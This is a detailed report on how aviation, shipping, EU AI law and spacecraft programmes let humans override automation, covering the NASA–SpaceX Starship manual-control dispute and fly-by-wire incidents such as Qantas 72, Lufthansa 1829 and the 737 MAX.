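The US rule for airliner autopilots, *Flight guidance system* (14 CFR 25.1329), assumes that pilots can fly the aircraft and specifies how they take back control from the automation. Each pilot must have a quick-disconnect button for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, and the button for the automatic throttle must be on the thrust levers. Designers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command.

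If a pilot pulls on the controls without pressing the button, the autopilot must not create a potential hazard, for example by trimming the aircraft against the pilot's pull. The crew must also be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the automatic throttle is working.

The rule sets two limits on transients when the automation disconnects. It defines a transient as a disturbance that neither the pilots nor the weather caused.

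| Conditions at disconnection | Largest transient allowed | What it may involve |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots or some discomfort in the cabin, with no significant loss of safety margin |
| Rare normal conditions, or something has failed | Significant | A significant loss of safety margin and possibly non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength |

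This requirement is stricter than NASA's override clause in one respect: the designer of an airliner has to make the handover survivable for an ordinary pilot, whereas NASA lets a designer leave out an override if the handover would be catastrophic. The difference is reasonable, since pilots can recover from mistakes much more easily in a cruising airliner than in a spacecraft during some phases of flight.

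Other paragraphs of the section cover what pilots must be told. After the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visible and audible warning that differs from every other cockpit warning. The displays must show the current mode and any mode waiting to take effect. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows only what the pilot selected. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a malfunction of the system must also not put the aircraft in danger, assuming that the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time," which is not defined in seconds. The section does not cover flight-control software that acts while the pilot is flying by hand.

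The FAA has begun to consider automating tasks in a way that leaves the pilot unable to take over. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four categories, which apply to individual tasks rather than whole aircraft. Assistive automation helps a pilot do the task. Supervised automation does the task while a pilot watches, ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no watching while it runs, but a pilot must do the task in conditions it can't handle. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the system must respond correctly in every operating condition. The framework is a basis for discussion and creates no new duties. Under its approach, a designer who removes an override would have to show that the automation can handle everything the pilot would have handled. The FAA also warns that designers have difficulty anticipating the variety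 of real operations.

### What the second pilot contributes

An airliner's manual override depends on a pilot being awake to use it. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, the arrangement could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

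The difficulties it identified were mostly human. A pilot flying alone may become drowsy or fall ill with nobody there to notice, or make a wrong entry with nobody to catch it before the aircraft acts on it. Even a trip to the toilet leaves the controls unattended, so an autopilot that needs supervision, in the FAA's terms, would sometimes have none. The resting pilot may not be able to take over quickly, because someone woken from deep sleep can be groggy for many minutes.

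In the earlier comparison of risks, a second pilot can therefore raise the chance of rescuing a failing flight and lower the chance that a needless or mistaken action becomes fatal. An automatic system that detected a sleeping pilot would provide only part of this protection. The study showed that the case for equal safety was incomplete. It did not show that flying with one pilot in cruise would cause more accidents, since airlines don't fly that way and there is no accident record to examine. EASA has since shifted its attention to how smarter cockpits could help two-pilot crews.

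### Ships with a master ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. It applies to cargo ships with functions that run by remote control or autonomously. Its underlying principle is that every such ship has a human master who is responsible for it, whatever mode it is in. Whether the master may be ashore depends on the technology and on whether anyone is aboard, but the master must have the means to intervene when necessary.

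A remote operations centre may control a ship, but only one centre can be responsible for it at a time. More than one person may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. These rules matter most during a handover, when each side might think the other has control. The ship also needs a fallback state, such as holding position or anchoring, for when the link fails or the ship meets conditions it was not designed for.

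The IMO chose to start with a voluntary code. It planned to adopt this code in May 2026 and gather experience with it, with a mandatory code due by July 2030 and in force from January 2032. Shipowners must follow a voluntary code only if a national authority or a contract requires it, so for now the master's power to intervene depends mainly on the country where the ship is registered.

"When necessary" is also a loose standard. In the open ocean, a master ashore may have many minutes to respond to a fault, so a satellite delay of a second or two hardly matters. In a narrow channel, a rudder fault can put the ship aground before a remote operator has understood the alarm. Someone specifying a remote centre has to work out how much time the operator would have to respond on each stretch of the voyage.

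### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

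The override requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to few vehicles. The Act doesn't cover conventional software, so it excludes most autopilots now flying. When a vehicle uses a learned model, the Act generally leaves override to the law for that kind of vehicle. It requires the EU to take its high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when writing new rules under those laws. EASA began consulting on such rules for aviation in late 2025.

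| System containing AI | Does Article 14 apply directly? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft and drones | No; EU aviation law | When new aviation rules take effect |
| Cars and lorries | No; EU vehicle-approval law | When new vehicle rules take effect |
| Equipment on merchant ships | No; EU marine-equipment law | When new marine rules take effect |
| Trains | No; EU rail law | When new rail rules take effect |
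| Safety components of pleasure boats and cable cars | Yes, if their own law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of road-traffic management | Yes, in most cases | 2 December 2027 |

The last two rows give postponed dates. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and from August 2027 to August 2028.

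As a result, Article 14 could apply to the software that controls a city's traffic signals but not to a robotaxi. The stop button the article describes would also be a poor model for some vehicles. A traffic controller can fall back to fixed signal timings, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. Sector rules that take Article 14 into account will have to define a safe state for each phase of a trip, and these states could differ.

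### Rewriting a vague requirement

Many specifications contain a sentence like "the crew shall be able to override the system." A supplier could satisfy it with a single abort button, or with a stick that works only while the computer is working. The following version, for an imaginary two-stage lunar lander, is harder to satisfy with such limited controls. The numbers are invented, and a real program would get them from analysis and simulator trials.

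> From 300 metres above the lunar surface until engine shutdown, either crew member shall be able to replace the automatic guidance's commands for attitude and rate of descent. Moving one guarded switch shall transfer control to the hand controller. A crew member in a pressure suit shall be able to reach both without unfastening a restraint, and both shall work when the guidance software has failed. After the alarm for a guidance fault, the crew shall have at least 12 seconds to regain stable control. The lander shall respond automatically to any fault that leaves less time. As an exception, the hand controller shall have no effect for 3 seconds after an abort separates the two stages, because turning the upper stage then could drive it into the lower one.

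The first sentence specifies the function and the phase, so an abort button alone would not meet the requirement. The next two describe the means, and would have ruled out the arrangement on Voskhod 2, where the crew had to leave their seats to orient the capsule.

The 12-second limit covers the time until the crew have stable control. A supplier who measured only takeover time, which ends when the crew first move the controls, could report a much shorter time even if the lander was still swinging at that point. If simulator crews need 15 seconds, the designer has to provide an earlier alarm, improve the controls or let the automation handle more of the faults.

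The exception states its reason and duration, so a reviewer can challenge both. It fits NASA's override clause because taking over during separation could be catastrophic. But the manual-control clause in HEOMD-003 has no matching exception, so the program might still need a waiver for those three seconds.

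## Spacecraft crews who asked for manual control and what they got

The first astronauts and cosmonauts flew before NASA had a written rule on manual control. They had to negotiate for it with engineers who had built capsules that could fly without a pilot. NASA now does much of the negotiating for its crews, and its hardest case so far is the Starship lunar lander.

### The lock on Vostok 1

Yuri Gagarin made the first human spaceflight on 12 April 1961, a single orbit in a Vostok capsule that could fly without any action from him. Vostok had no onboard computer. Timers, sensors and relays turned the craft, fired the braking engine and released the cabin, as they had on test flights carrying dogs and a mannequin. Gagarin also had a hand controller for turning the capsule and a way to fire the engine himself, but neither would work until he entered a three-digit code.

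The lock was there because nobody knew what weightlessness would do to a person's mind. Pilots had experienced it for well under a minute at a time in diving aircraft, and some of the program's advisers feared that a man alone in orbit might panic or go insane. If he fired the braking engine with the capsule pointing the wrong way, he could raise his orbit instead of leaving it. The code was a rough test of sanity, since a man who could find three digits and enter them correctly was probably fit to fly. Controllers could have radioed the code to him, but the radio might fail in the same emergency, so they put it in a sealed envelope in the cabin.

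Several of the people responsible didn't trust the envelope as Gagarin's only source for the code either. By their later accounts, Oleg Ivanovsky, a lead designer who helped Gagarin into the capsule, told him the code (1-2-5) before launch and found that he already knew it, though the accounts differ on who had told him first. Secrecy was the weakest part of the arrangement, because entering three digits would have guarded against a bumped lever or a moment's panic just as well with the code painted beside the keypad. Gagarin would then not have had to open an envelope in an emergency.

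Gagarin never used the code, because the automatic system lined up the capsule and fired the engine correctly. Afterwards, a bundle of cables kept the cabin tied to the equipment module, and the two tumbled together for about ten minutes until the heat of re-entry burned through the cables. A hand controller could not have cut them, but manual control might have mattered more if the automatic braking had failed. The rocket had put Gagarin in a higher orbit than planned, and his ten days of supplies might have run out before the capsule fell back by itself.

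Gherman Titov spent a day in orbit in August 1961. He felt sick and disoriented, but he still turned Vostok 2 by hand without difficulty. One flight could not prove that a sick pilot could still fly competently, but it was the best evidence available.

### What the Mercury astronauts asked for

American engineers shared the worry about weightlessness. They also needed an automatic capsule because they planned to fly it empty, and then with chimpanzees, before putting a man in it. The seven military test pilots NASA chose in April 1959 disliked being treated as cargo. That year, one of them, Donald Slayton, argued to the Society of Experimental Test Pilots that the capsule needed a trained pilot.

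NASA's specification for the Mercury spacecraft included a hand controller in 1958, before the agency had chosen any astronauts, contrary to the popular story that the seven Mercury astronauts forced manual control on reluctant engineers. The astronauts did obtain a better view, a hatch they could open themselves and finer control. Most of these changes came between the first and second American spaceflights.

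| | Alan Shepard's *Freedom 7*, May 1961 | Gus Grissom's *Liberty Bell 7*, July 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Two small side portholes and a periscope | A large window in front of the astronaut, and a periscope |
| Hatch | Mechanical latches; 69 pounds | Explosive bolts that the astronaut could fire; 23 pounds |
| Manual control | Hand controller that set the thrust | The same, plus a mode in which it set the rate of turn |

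The hand controller could move the capsule in two ways. A mechanical linkage opened valves to a separate set of thrusters, which had their own fuel and would still work if the automatic system's electronics failed. The controller could also send electrical signals to the automatic system's thrusters. An astronaut could leave both modes on at once and burn fuel from both tanks, as Scott Carpenter did for part of the 1962 flight that ended about 250 miles off course.

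Shepard tested manual control on his fifteen-minute flight by taking over one axis at a time. The case for manual control grew stronger in November 1961, when a faulty thruster made the NASA capsule carrying a chimpanzee called Enos drift in orbit. The automatic system used fuel correcting the drift again and again, and controllers ended the flight after two orbits instead of three. NASA's engineers thought an astronaut could have dealt with the fault. John Glenn had similar thruster trouble near the end of his first orbit in February 1962 and flew most of the remaining two orbits by hand.

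The new hatch blew off while Grissom was waiting in the ocean for a helicopter. He nearly drowned, and the capsule sank. He insisted that he hadn't touched the plunger that fired the bolts. Nobody has established the cause, but when Wally Schirra fired his own hatch on purpose after a later flight, the plunger's recoil bruised his hand, and Grissom had had no such mark. NASA kept the hatch, which the crews had asked for as a means of escape, but had the astronaut leave the safety pin in place until the helicopter had hooked on and taken up the slack. This prevented the crew from firing the hatch when doing so was most likely to sink the capsule.

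### Touchscreens on Crew Dragon

In 2014 NASA hired SpaceX to carry crews to the International Space Station in Crew Dragon, a capsule that runs conventional software and can make the whole trip by itself. SpaceX first wanted the crew to use only touchscreens, while NASA asked for a more direct way of flying, according to Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026). *Отсутствие ручного управления у Starship создаст угрозу американским астронавтам на Луне*, on the Russian site VPK.name, adds that NASA wanted an aircraft-style stick like those in its earlier spacecraft. The two sides settled on manual flying through the touchscreens. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the finished capsule, which has no stick. The crew tap arrows on a screen to turn or shift the capsule, and the flight computer works out which thrusters to fire. The capsule also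 has a few physical buttons and an abort handle for emergencies.

The compromise suits docking. A capsule covers the last metres to the station at well below walking pace, so a pilot can tap, watch the result and tap again. A stick is better for faster manoeuvres, because a pilot can hold a steady command with it and feel its position without looking down. Doug Hurley, who commanded the first crewed flight in May 2020, told reporters beforehand that he expected the screens to work well for approaching the station but did not recommend them for every kind of flying. He tried the manual controls twice on the way there, the second time about 220 metres out, and then let the software dock the capsule.

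NASA also granted SpaceX a waiver from its manual-control requirement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) and *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* by Richard Tribou of the Orlando Sentinel. Tribou notes that Dragon has made all its dockings with the station autonomously. Neither article specifies which flight phases the waiver covers.

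The waiver can't cover every phase of flight, since Hurley flew the capsule by hand in open space and on the approach. The early climb through the atmosphere probably didn't need a waiver, because NASA's rule already has an exception for it. That leaves the upper part of the climb, the final contact with the station, the braking burn and re-entry. Re-entry seems the most likely. A capsule steers through the air by rolling to point its small amount of lift, within tight limits on heat and deceleration, and a person pressed into a seat at several times their normal weight would struggle to tap a screen accurately. This is an inference from the design, and only the waiver could confirm it.

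Whether Dragon is a useful precedent for a lunar lander depends on which phases of flight the waiver covers. During re-entry a pilot can see very little that the computer lacks data on, but a pilot landing on the Moon may see a boulder that the computer hasn't detected.

No Dragon crew has needed manual control to save a flight, but a crew on Boeing's Starliner, NASA's other commercial capsule, may have. On Starliner's first crewed flight, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as the craft approached the station. Tribou writes that manual control helped the astronauts counter the failures, whereas VPK.name says that the crew had no effective means of control. Both are partly right. The commander, Butch Wilmore, took over with a hand controller and held the craft near the station, but his commands went to the same thrusters as the computer's, so with several out he could no longer move the craft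 in every direction. Holding the craft there gave controllers on the ground time to restart most of the failed thrusters by remote command, and the software then completed the docking.

### The inspector general's findings on Starship

SpaceX is building a version of Starship to carry two astronauts at a time from lunar orbit to the Moon's south pole and back. Little about its controls is public. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) observed that NASA and its lander companies had mostly kept quiet about their work. The main source is therefore report IG-26-004, dated 10 March 2026, by NASA's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency.

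NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* reports that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether SpaceX's approach to landing meets the "intent" of the manual-control requirement, which is that the crew can override the automated systems during descent. The report doesn't describe the design in dispute. The word "intent" suggests that SpaceX thinks its design satisfies the wording of the requirement, but NASA's engineers think it would be of too little use in an emergency. A screen on which the crew could pick another landing spot would be an example, because NASA doesn't count choosing from the guidance software's options as manual control. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether SpaceX has proposed anything like that.

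NASA's lander program keeps a list of risks, including one about SpaceX's manual control, for which the inspector general reported a "worsening trend". This meant that the staff tracking the problem thought they were getting further from an acceptable solution, not that Starship had become more dangerous to fly. They thought so even though SpaceX had told NASA that it acknowledged the requirement and was committed to meeting it.

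The inspector general was most concerned about timing. At a critical design review, NASA and a company check that a design is detailed enough to build. Reaching that review without a concrete solution "may lock in automation as the only available landing method," the inspector general wrote in a passage quoted by SpacePolicyOnline. The alternatives would be expensive late changes or a request from SpaceX for a waiver to protect the schedule. The audit put the review in August 2026, according to the trade site New Space Economy.

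The warning is reasonable, because manual control involves much more than a stick, and the other requirements are harder to add to a finished cabin than to include in the original design. The crew need a place to stand or sit where they can see the ground, through windows or by camera. Manual commands need a separate path through the wiring and computers if they are to work after the guidance software fails. The lander must also carry propellant for a slower landing. Hovering over the Moon for 30 seconds uses 1.62 × 30, or about 49 metres per second, of the speed change that the engines can deliver. With an exhaust speed of 3.6 kilometres per second, that takes about 1.4% of the lander's mass, or 2.7 tonnes if the lander weighs 200 tonnes (an assumed figure). Tankers would first have to lift that propellant into Earth orbit, along with the extra needed to carry it to the Moon.

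### How far Dragon is a precedent

SpaceX could cite the Dragon waiver if it asked for another one, but the inspector general has already pointed out that the cargo version flew for years before Dragon carried people, and that Starship won't have comparable experience in the conditions of a crewed lunar mission.

The first cargo Dragon made 22 flights between 2010 and early 2020. One was lost when its rocket broke up, and 20 reached the station. By the 3/n rule of thumb, 20 trips without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 15%. The station's robotic arm caught those capsules, so the flights didn't test docking, which Crew Dragon first did without a crew in 2019. But the cargo flights revealed faults in navigation, thrusters and re-entry that SpaceX could fix before it carried a crew, which was probably more useful to NASA than the statistics.

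Starship has much further to go, and none of its 15 flights has gone near the Moon. It first reached orbit in September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, after one of its three main engines had shut down early (WAM, *SpaceX’s latest Starship engine failure could affect Nasa’s Moon mission programme*, 2026, citing Reuters). On the next flight, in November, a Starship made 14 orbits and returned to the launch tower, whose mechanical arms caught it (Mediafax, *Imagini incredibile. O navă uriașă a revenit pe Pământ*, 2026). The catch is impressive evidence of precise automatic flying, but the tower stands at a surveyed position on a planet with satellite navigation.

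NASA requires only one uncrewed lunar landing from each lander before people ride in it, a member of the agency's safety panel noted in October (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026)). One success is weak statistical evidence of safety. The 3/n rule doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 95% after a single clean landing. A lander that crashed nineteen times in twenty would still have a 5% chance of passing. NASA will therefore have to judge the automatic landing mostly from simulations and component tests, and the inspector general was right that Dragon's waiver does little to justify one for Starship.

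### The case for letting the software land

SpaceX has said little in public about its side of the dispute. Developments Today's *A Critical Design Dispute* says the company would rather rely entirely on autonomous systems, but gives no source. Lega Nerd makes nearly the same claim. The claim is best treated as press inference, because the only position the inspector general attributes to SpaceX is that it intends to comply.

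SpaceX's record suggests an argument for automated landing, though the company might not put it this way. Its Falcon 9 boosters have landed themselves more than 500 times, using conventional software that recalculates the best path to the ground during the descent. The software can also detect when a landing is going wrong. On the November flight, the Super Heavy booster's engines stopped too early during the descent. Kate Tice, a SpaceX presenter, said the guidance system had detected that the booster was out of position and diverted it over the water (Mediafax). The booster exploded without hitting the launch site. The Moon has no sea, so a lander in similar trouble would have to find another patch of ground or climb back to orbit.

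The Moon's south pole is a difficult place to land for either a person or a computer. Slopes there reach 20 degrees, but NASA wants the lander to tilt no more than 8 degrees after landing, and the inspector general thinks leftover momentum could tip over the 171-foot-tall vehicle (Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026)). A pilot would probably have to cancel sideways drift more exactly than Armstrong did in his 23-foot-tall lander.

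A pilot would also see less than Armstrong did. The Sun was about 11 degrees above the horizon when he landed. Near the pole it never rises more than a few degrees, so long shadows hide craters and rocks. Radar and lasers work without sunlight. According to New Space Economy, NASA has been helping the lander companies with hazard detection and the design of manual controls. If Starship's software can detect boulders, which Apollo's could not, the best argument from Apollo 11 for having a person choose the landing place becomes much weaker.

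Sensors also fail, though, as recent robotic landers show. Automatic lunar landings in the 2020s failed often enough to worry about, although VPK.name overstates the problem in writing that almost every one ended in a crash or a toppled craft. Two Chinese landers, one Indian and one American came down upright. In April 2023, the first lander from the Japanese company ispace passed over the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude suddenly jumped by about three kilometres. Its conventional software was programmed to reject such jumps, so it stopped using the altimeter. The software then calculated that the lander had reached the surface when it was still about five kilometres up, and kept it descending slowly until the propellant ran out.

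A person aboard with a window or an independent altitude reading would very likely have noticed the failure. Whether they could have saved the landing depends on how soon they noticed and how much propellant was left. People on Earth would have had a harder job, because a signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way. This kind of failure is the best reason to give Starship's crew real control. To use that control, the crew would need information that doesn't come through the software they are checking.

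How often the crew take over also matters. NASA's limit for the chance of losing the crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40, or 25 per 1,000 missions, and Starship meets it by current estimates (New Space Economy). Suppose that a tenth of that risk, 1 in 400, comes from guidance failures during the landing, and that crews, as in the earlier invented example, rescue six in ten failing landings and crash in one of every fifty needless takeovers. The override would then prevent 1.5 accidents per 1,000 landings, before counting crashes from needless takeovers.

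If crews take over needlessly on one landing in fifty, they cause 0.4 accidents per 1,000 landings, and the override is well worth having. If they take over every time, as all six Apollo crews did, they cause about 20. Flying every landing by hand would make sense only if fewer than about one in 670 hand-flown landings killed the crew. These figures are made up, but the difference between 0.4 and 20 would remain large even if they changed considerably. NASA can therefore require manual control for Starship without wanting astronauts to use it routinely, and the conditions for taking over deserve as much attention as the controls.

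### Where the dispute stood in November 2026

The inspector general recommended that NASA's lander program review the Dragon waiver with the Commercial Crew Program, which had overseen it, and look for lessons. NASA agreed, SpacePolicyOnline reports. This commits the agency only to a review, not to any particular controls. According to New Space Economy, the recommendation is to be completed before NASA certifies the lander, which happens after the critical design review. If NASA works to that deadline, the lessons could come after the design is fixed.

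NASA has some bargaining power. It pays SpaceX a fixed price as the company reaches agreed milestones, so it can't order a new cockpit without paying more. But SpaceX has had to ask for more time, and when it did so earlier, NASA got a test of liftoff from the lunar surface in return. NASA could ask for a manual-control demonstration in exchange for another extension.

NASA had an opportunity in 2026, when it revised both companies' lander contracts. In October it announced that SpaceX would add two demonstrations of its crew cabin. These could show whether a crew can see and reach what they need for a manual landing, but the announcement doesn't mention manual control. The safety panel's public remarks that month focused on other hazards, including untried refuelling in orbit and fewer ways to abort than Apollo had.

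Neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have announced a settlement or a waiver by mid-November. It was also not publicly known whether the design review had taken place, and the contract changes may have changed its date. The two sides may have agreed on something privately. An outsider could tell from the final wording of the requirement in SpaceX's contract, any request for relief from it, and the results of simulator landings in which the guidance software has failed.

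### Blue Moon and Lanyue

SpaceX may not make the first landing. NASA is also paying Blue Origin to build a lander called Blue Moon, and it won't choose between the two until testing makes the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

Blue Origin had not made its key decisions on manual control when the inspector general reported. That was late for a vehicle whose critical design review was due in the summer of 2026, although the company also still had to finish nearly half of the changes requested at its previous review. Blue Moon may be easier to land by hand than Starship because its crew would ride much closer to the surface. It is 53 feet tall and its crew enter about six feet above the ground, while Starship's cabin is more than 115 feet up. Blue Origin's revised contract adds human-in-the-loop testing,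 in which people operate the equipment. These tests would be well suited to trying manual landings, but NASA hasn't said that they will include any.

China plans to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030 in a vehicle called Lanyue. The crews' training simulator has a manual option, so the designers seem to expect that a crew might fly at least part of the landing. This would fit earlier Chinese practice. In June 2012 the crew of Shenzhou 9 let the automatic system dock with the Tiangong-1 space laboratory. Several days later they backed away and docked again by hand to prove that they could.

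A manual control in a simulator doesn't show whether the crew can use it all the way to the surface, or whether their commands pass through the same software that may have failed. China has no public equivalent of the inspector general's report, so outsiders know even less about any disagreement between Lanyue's crews and its engineers than about the one between NASA and SpaceX.

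## Dividing authority between pilot and computer

A fly-by-wire airliner sends every movement of the pilot's stick through a computer, so its designers have to decide what the computer should do with a dangerous command. Airbus and Boeing chose different answers, and investigators have since examined what happens when the computer is wrong. These flight controls all run conventional software, as do the emergency systems that can now take over some fighters and small aircraft.

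### From advice to takeover

If a pilot pulls the nose up too far, the wing's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes so steep that the airflow over the wing breaks down. The wing then stalls, losing much of its lift. The computer can advise the pilot by sounding a warning and shaking the control column. It can resist by making the column heavier to pull, or refuse by holding the angle just below the stalling point however hard the pilot pulls. It can also take over and push the nose down itself. Each step protects more against a pilot's mistake but makes a computer's mistake harder to correct.

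Airbus uses hard limits, which a pilot can't override in normal operation. An A320 won't bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than about 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity) or exceed a maximum angle of attack, even with the stick held against its stop. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits, which a pilot can override with force. Past 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back toward level, but a pilot who keeps turning it can bank further.

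Stall-protection software on an Airbus lets a pilot who has to climb away from a mountain pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can give, without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling. In January 2009, Chesley Sullenberger landed an A320 on the Hudson River after birds had stopped both engines. The NTSB found that the software let him pull fully back without risk of stalling, but that it also softened his last nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water.

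Supporters of soft limits can point to China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and dived some 30,000 feet in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, which bent the aircraft, but everyone survived. A pull-out limited to 2.5 g needs roughly 2.7 times as much height at the same speed. However, a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive. Fatal accidents to Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire airliners are too rare, and have too many other causes, to show which kind of limit is safer.

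### When an Airbus gives up its limits

Hard limits are only as reliable as the measurements they depend on, so Airbus designed its computers to be able to drop the limits. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, describes three control laws, which are the rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

| Control law | Protections | What the stick does in pitch |
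|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | Commands a change in the flight path, within the hard limits |
| Alternate | Some | Usually much the same, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Direct | None | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick |

The computers fall back when they lose or reject too many inputs. This is sensible because enforcing a limit with bad data could be worse than having no limit. But pilots may suddenly lose a protection they have relied on for years, as happened to the crew of Air France 447, who stalled an A330 in 2009. The fallback also depends on the computers detecting that the data are bad, which they failed to do on two other flights.

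### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, including high angles of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, concludes that the unit was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another.

The flight-control computers normally averaged the first two of their three angle-of-attack readings. If one of those two jumped away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could enter the calculation as the stored value expired. The computers then reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and commanded the nose down.

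The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later.

The captain, Kevin Sullivan, has said he pulled back at once but the aircraft didn't respond at first. In normal law, the stall protection had priority over his stick. He regained control when the false command ended, and after the second dive the computers switched to alternate law, which removed the protection that had caused the trouble. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

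Giving the pilots more manual authority would have done little to protect the passengers, because the harm was done before most pilots could have reacted. The software had to be fixed, so Airbus rewrote how it processed the readings. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. It judged that the design met the certification limit for a "hazardous" failure, which is looser than the limit for a catastrophic one.

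### Lufthansa 1829

Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321, left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people aboard. The A321 measures angle of attack with three small vanes on the outside of the fuselage. About eight minutes after takeoff, in air at −35 °C, two of them froze and kept reading about 4.5 degrees however the aircraft moved.

The frozen reading was harmless until the aircraft sped up. The stall protection activates at an angle Airbus calls AlphaProt, which falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the A321 was nearing 31,000 feet, AlphaProt had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. This normally gives the pilot control, but here it activated the protection.

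The computers lowered the nose to bring the angle of attack down to AlphaProt. The frozen vanes registered no change, so the computers kept pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose kept dropping.

Pulling the stick back had less effect than usual because, under the protection, the stick commands an angle of attack. Releasing it commands AlphaProt, and holding it fully back commands the maximum, AlphaMax, which was 5.8 degrees at that moment. The pilot could raise the nose only by commanding more than the 4.5 degrees that the computers were reading. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, but he had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold that altitude.

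The outcome could have been worse, because AlphaMax also falls as speed rises, and a diving aircraft gains speed. If AlphaMax had dropped below the frozen reading, even holding the stick fully back would have commanded a smaller angle than the computers were reading, and the nose would have kept going down. Airbus warned its customers about this possibility a month later.

The third vane worked throughout, but the computers reject any reading too far from the average of the three. The two frozen vanes skewed that average, so the computers rejected the working vane's reading.

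The crew found no procedure for the problem in their handbook, so they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who had received the three readings automatically. The crew first switched off the air data unit connected to the good vane, which changed nothing. The technicians then worked out that the other two vanes might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off one of the units connected to those vanes, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. The commander no longer had to pull back on the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

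The crew took 55 minutes to regain normal handling. They had the height and fuel to take that long, which they would not have had just after takeoff. In December, Airbus published a procedure for switching off two of the three units as soon as the symptoms appear, and EASA made it mandatory the next day.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has cables and hydraulics between the column and the elevators, yet software acting on bad data overpowered two crews who were pulling back hard. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Bishoftu on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

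The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack they produce lift that tips the nose up, so the control column feels too light just when regulators want it to get heavier. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

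The first version of MCAS activated only if an accelerometer also registered a hard manoeuvre. Boeing removed that condition when it extended the system to low speeds, so MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack vane. On both flights, that vane gave false readings. Lion Air's read 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed more briefly each time, and the aircraft dived.

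Pulling back on the column was not enough to counter MCAS because the stabiliser, which MCAS moved, is much larger than the elevators, which the column moves. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing bypassed this safeguard because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, and so abandoned its own principle that pilots should be able to override the computer by applying force to the controls.

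The pilots knew nothing of this. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials responsible for training didn't know that Boeing was extending the system to low speeds. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. It also had a commercial reason, because it had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury acquitted one of them the following year.)

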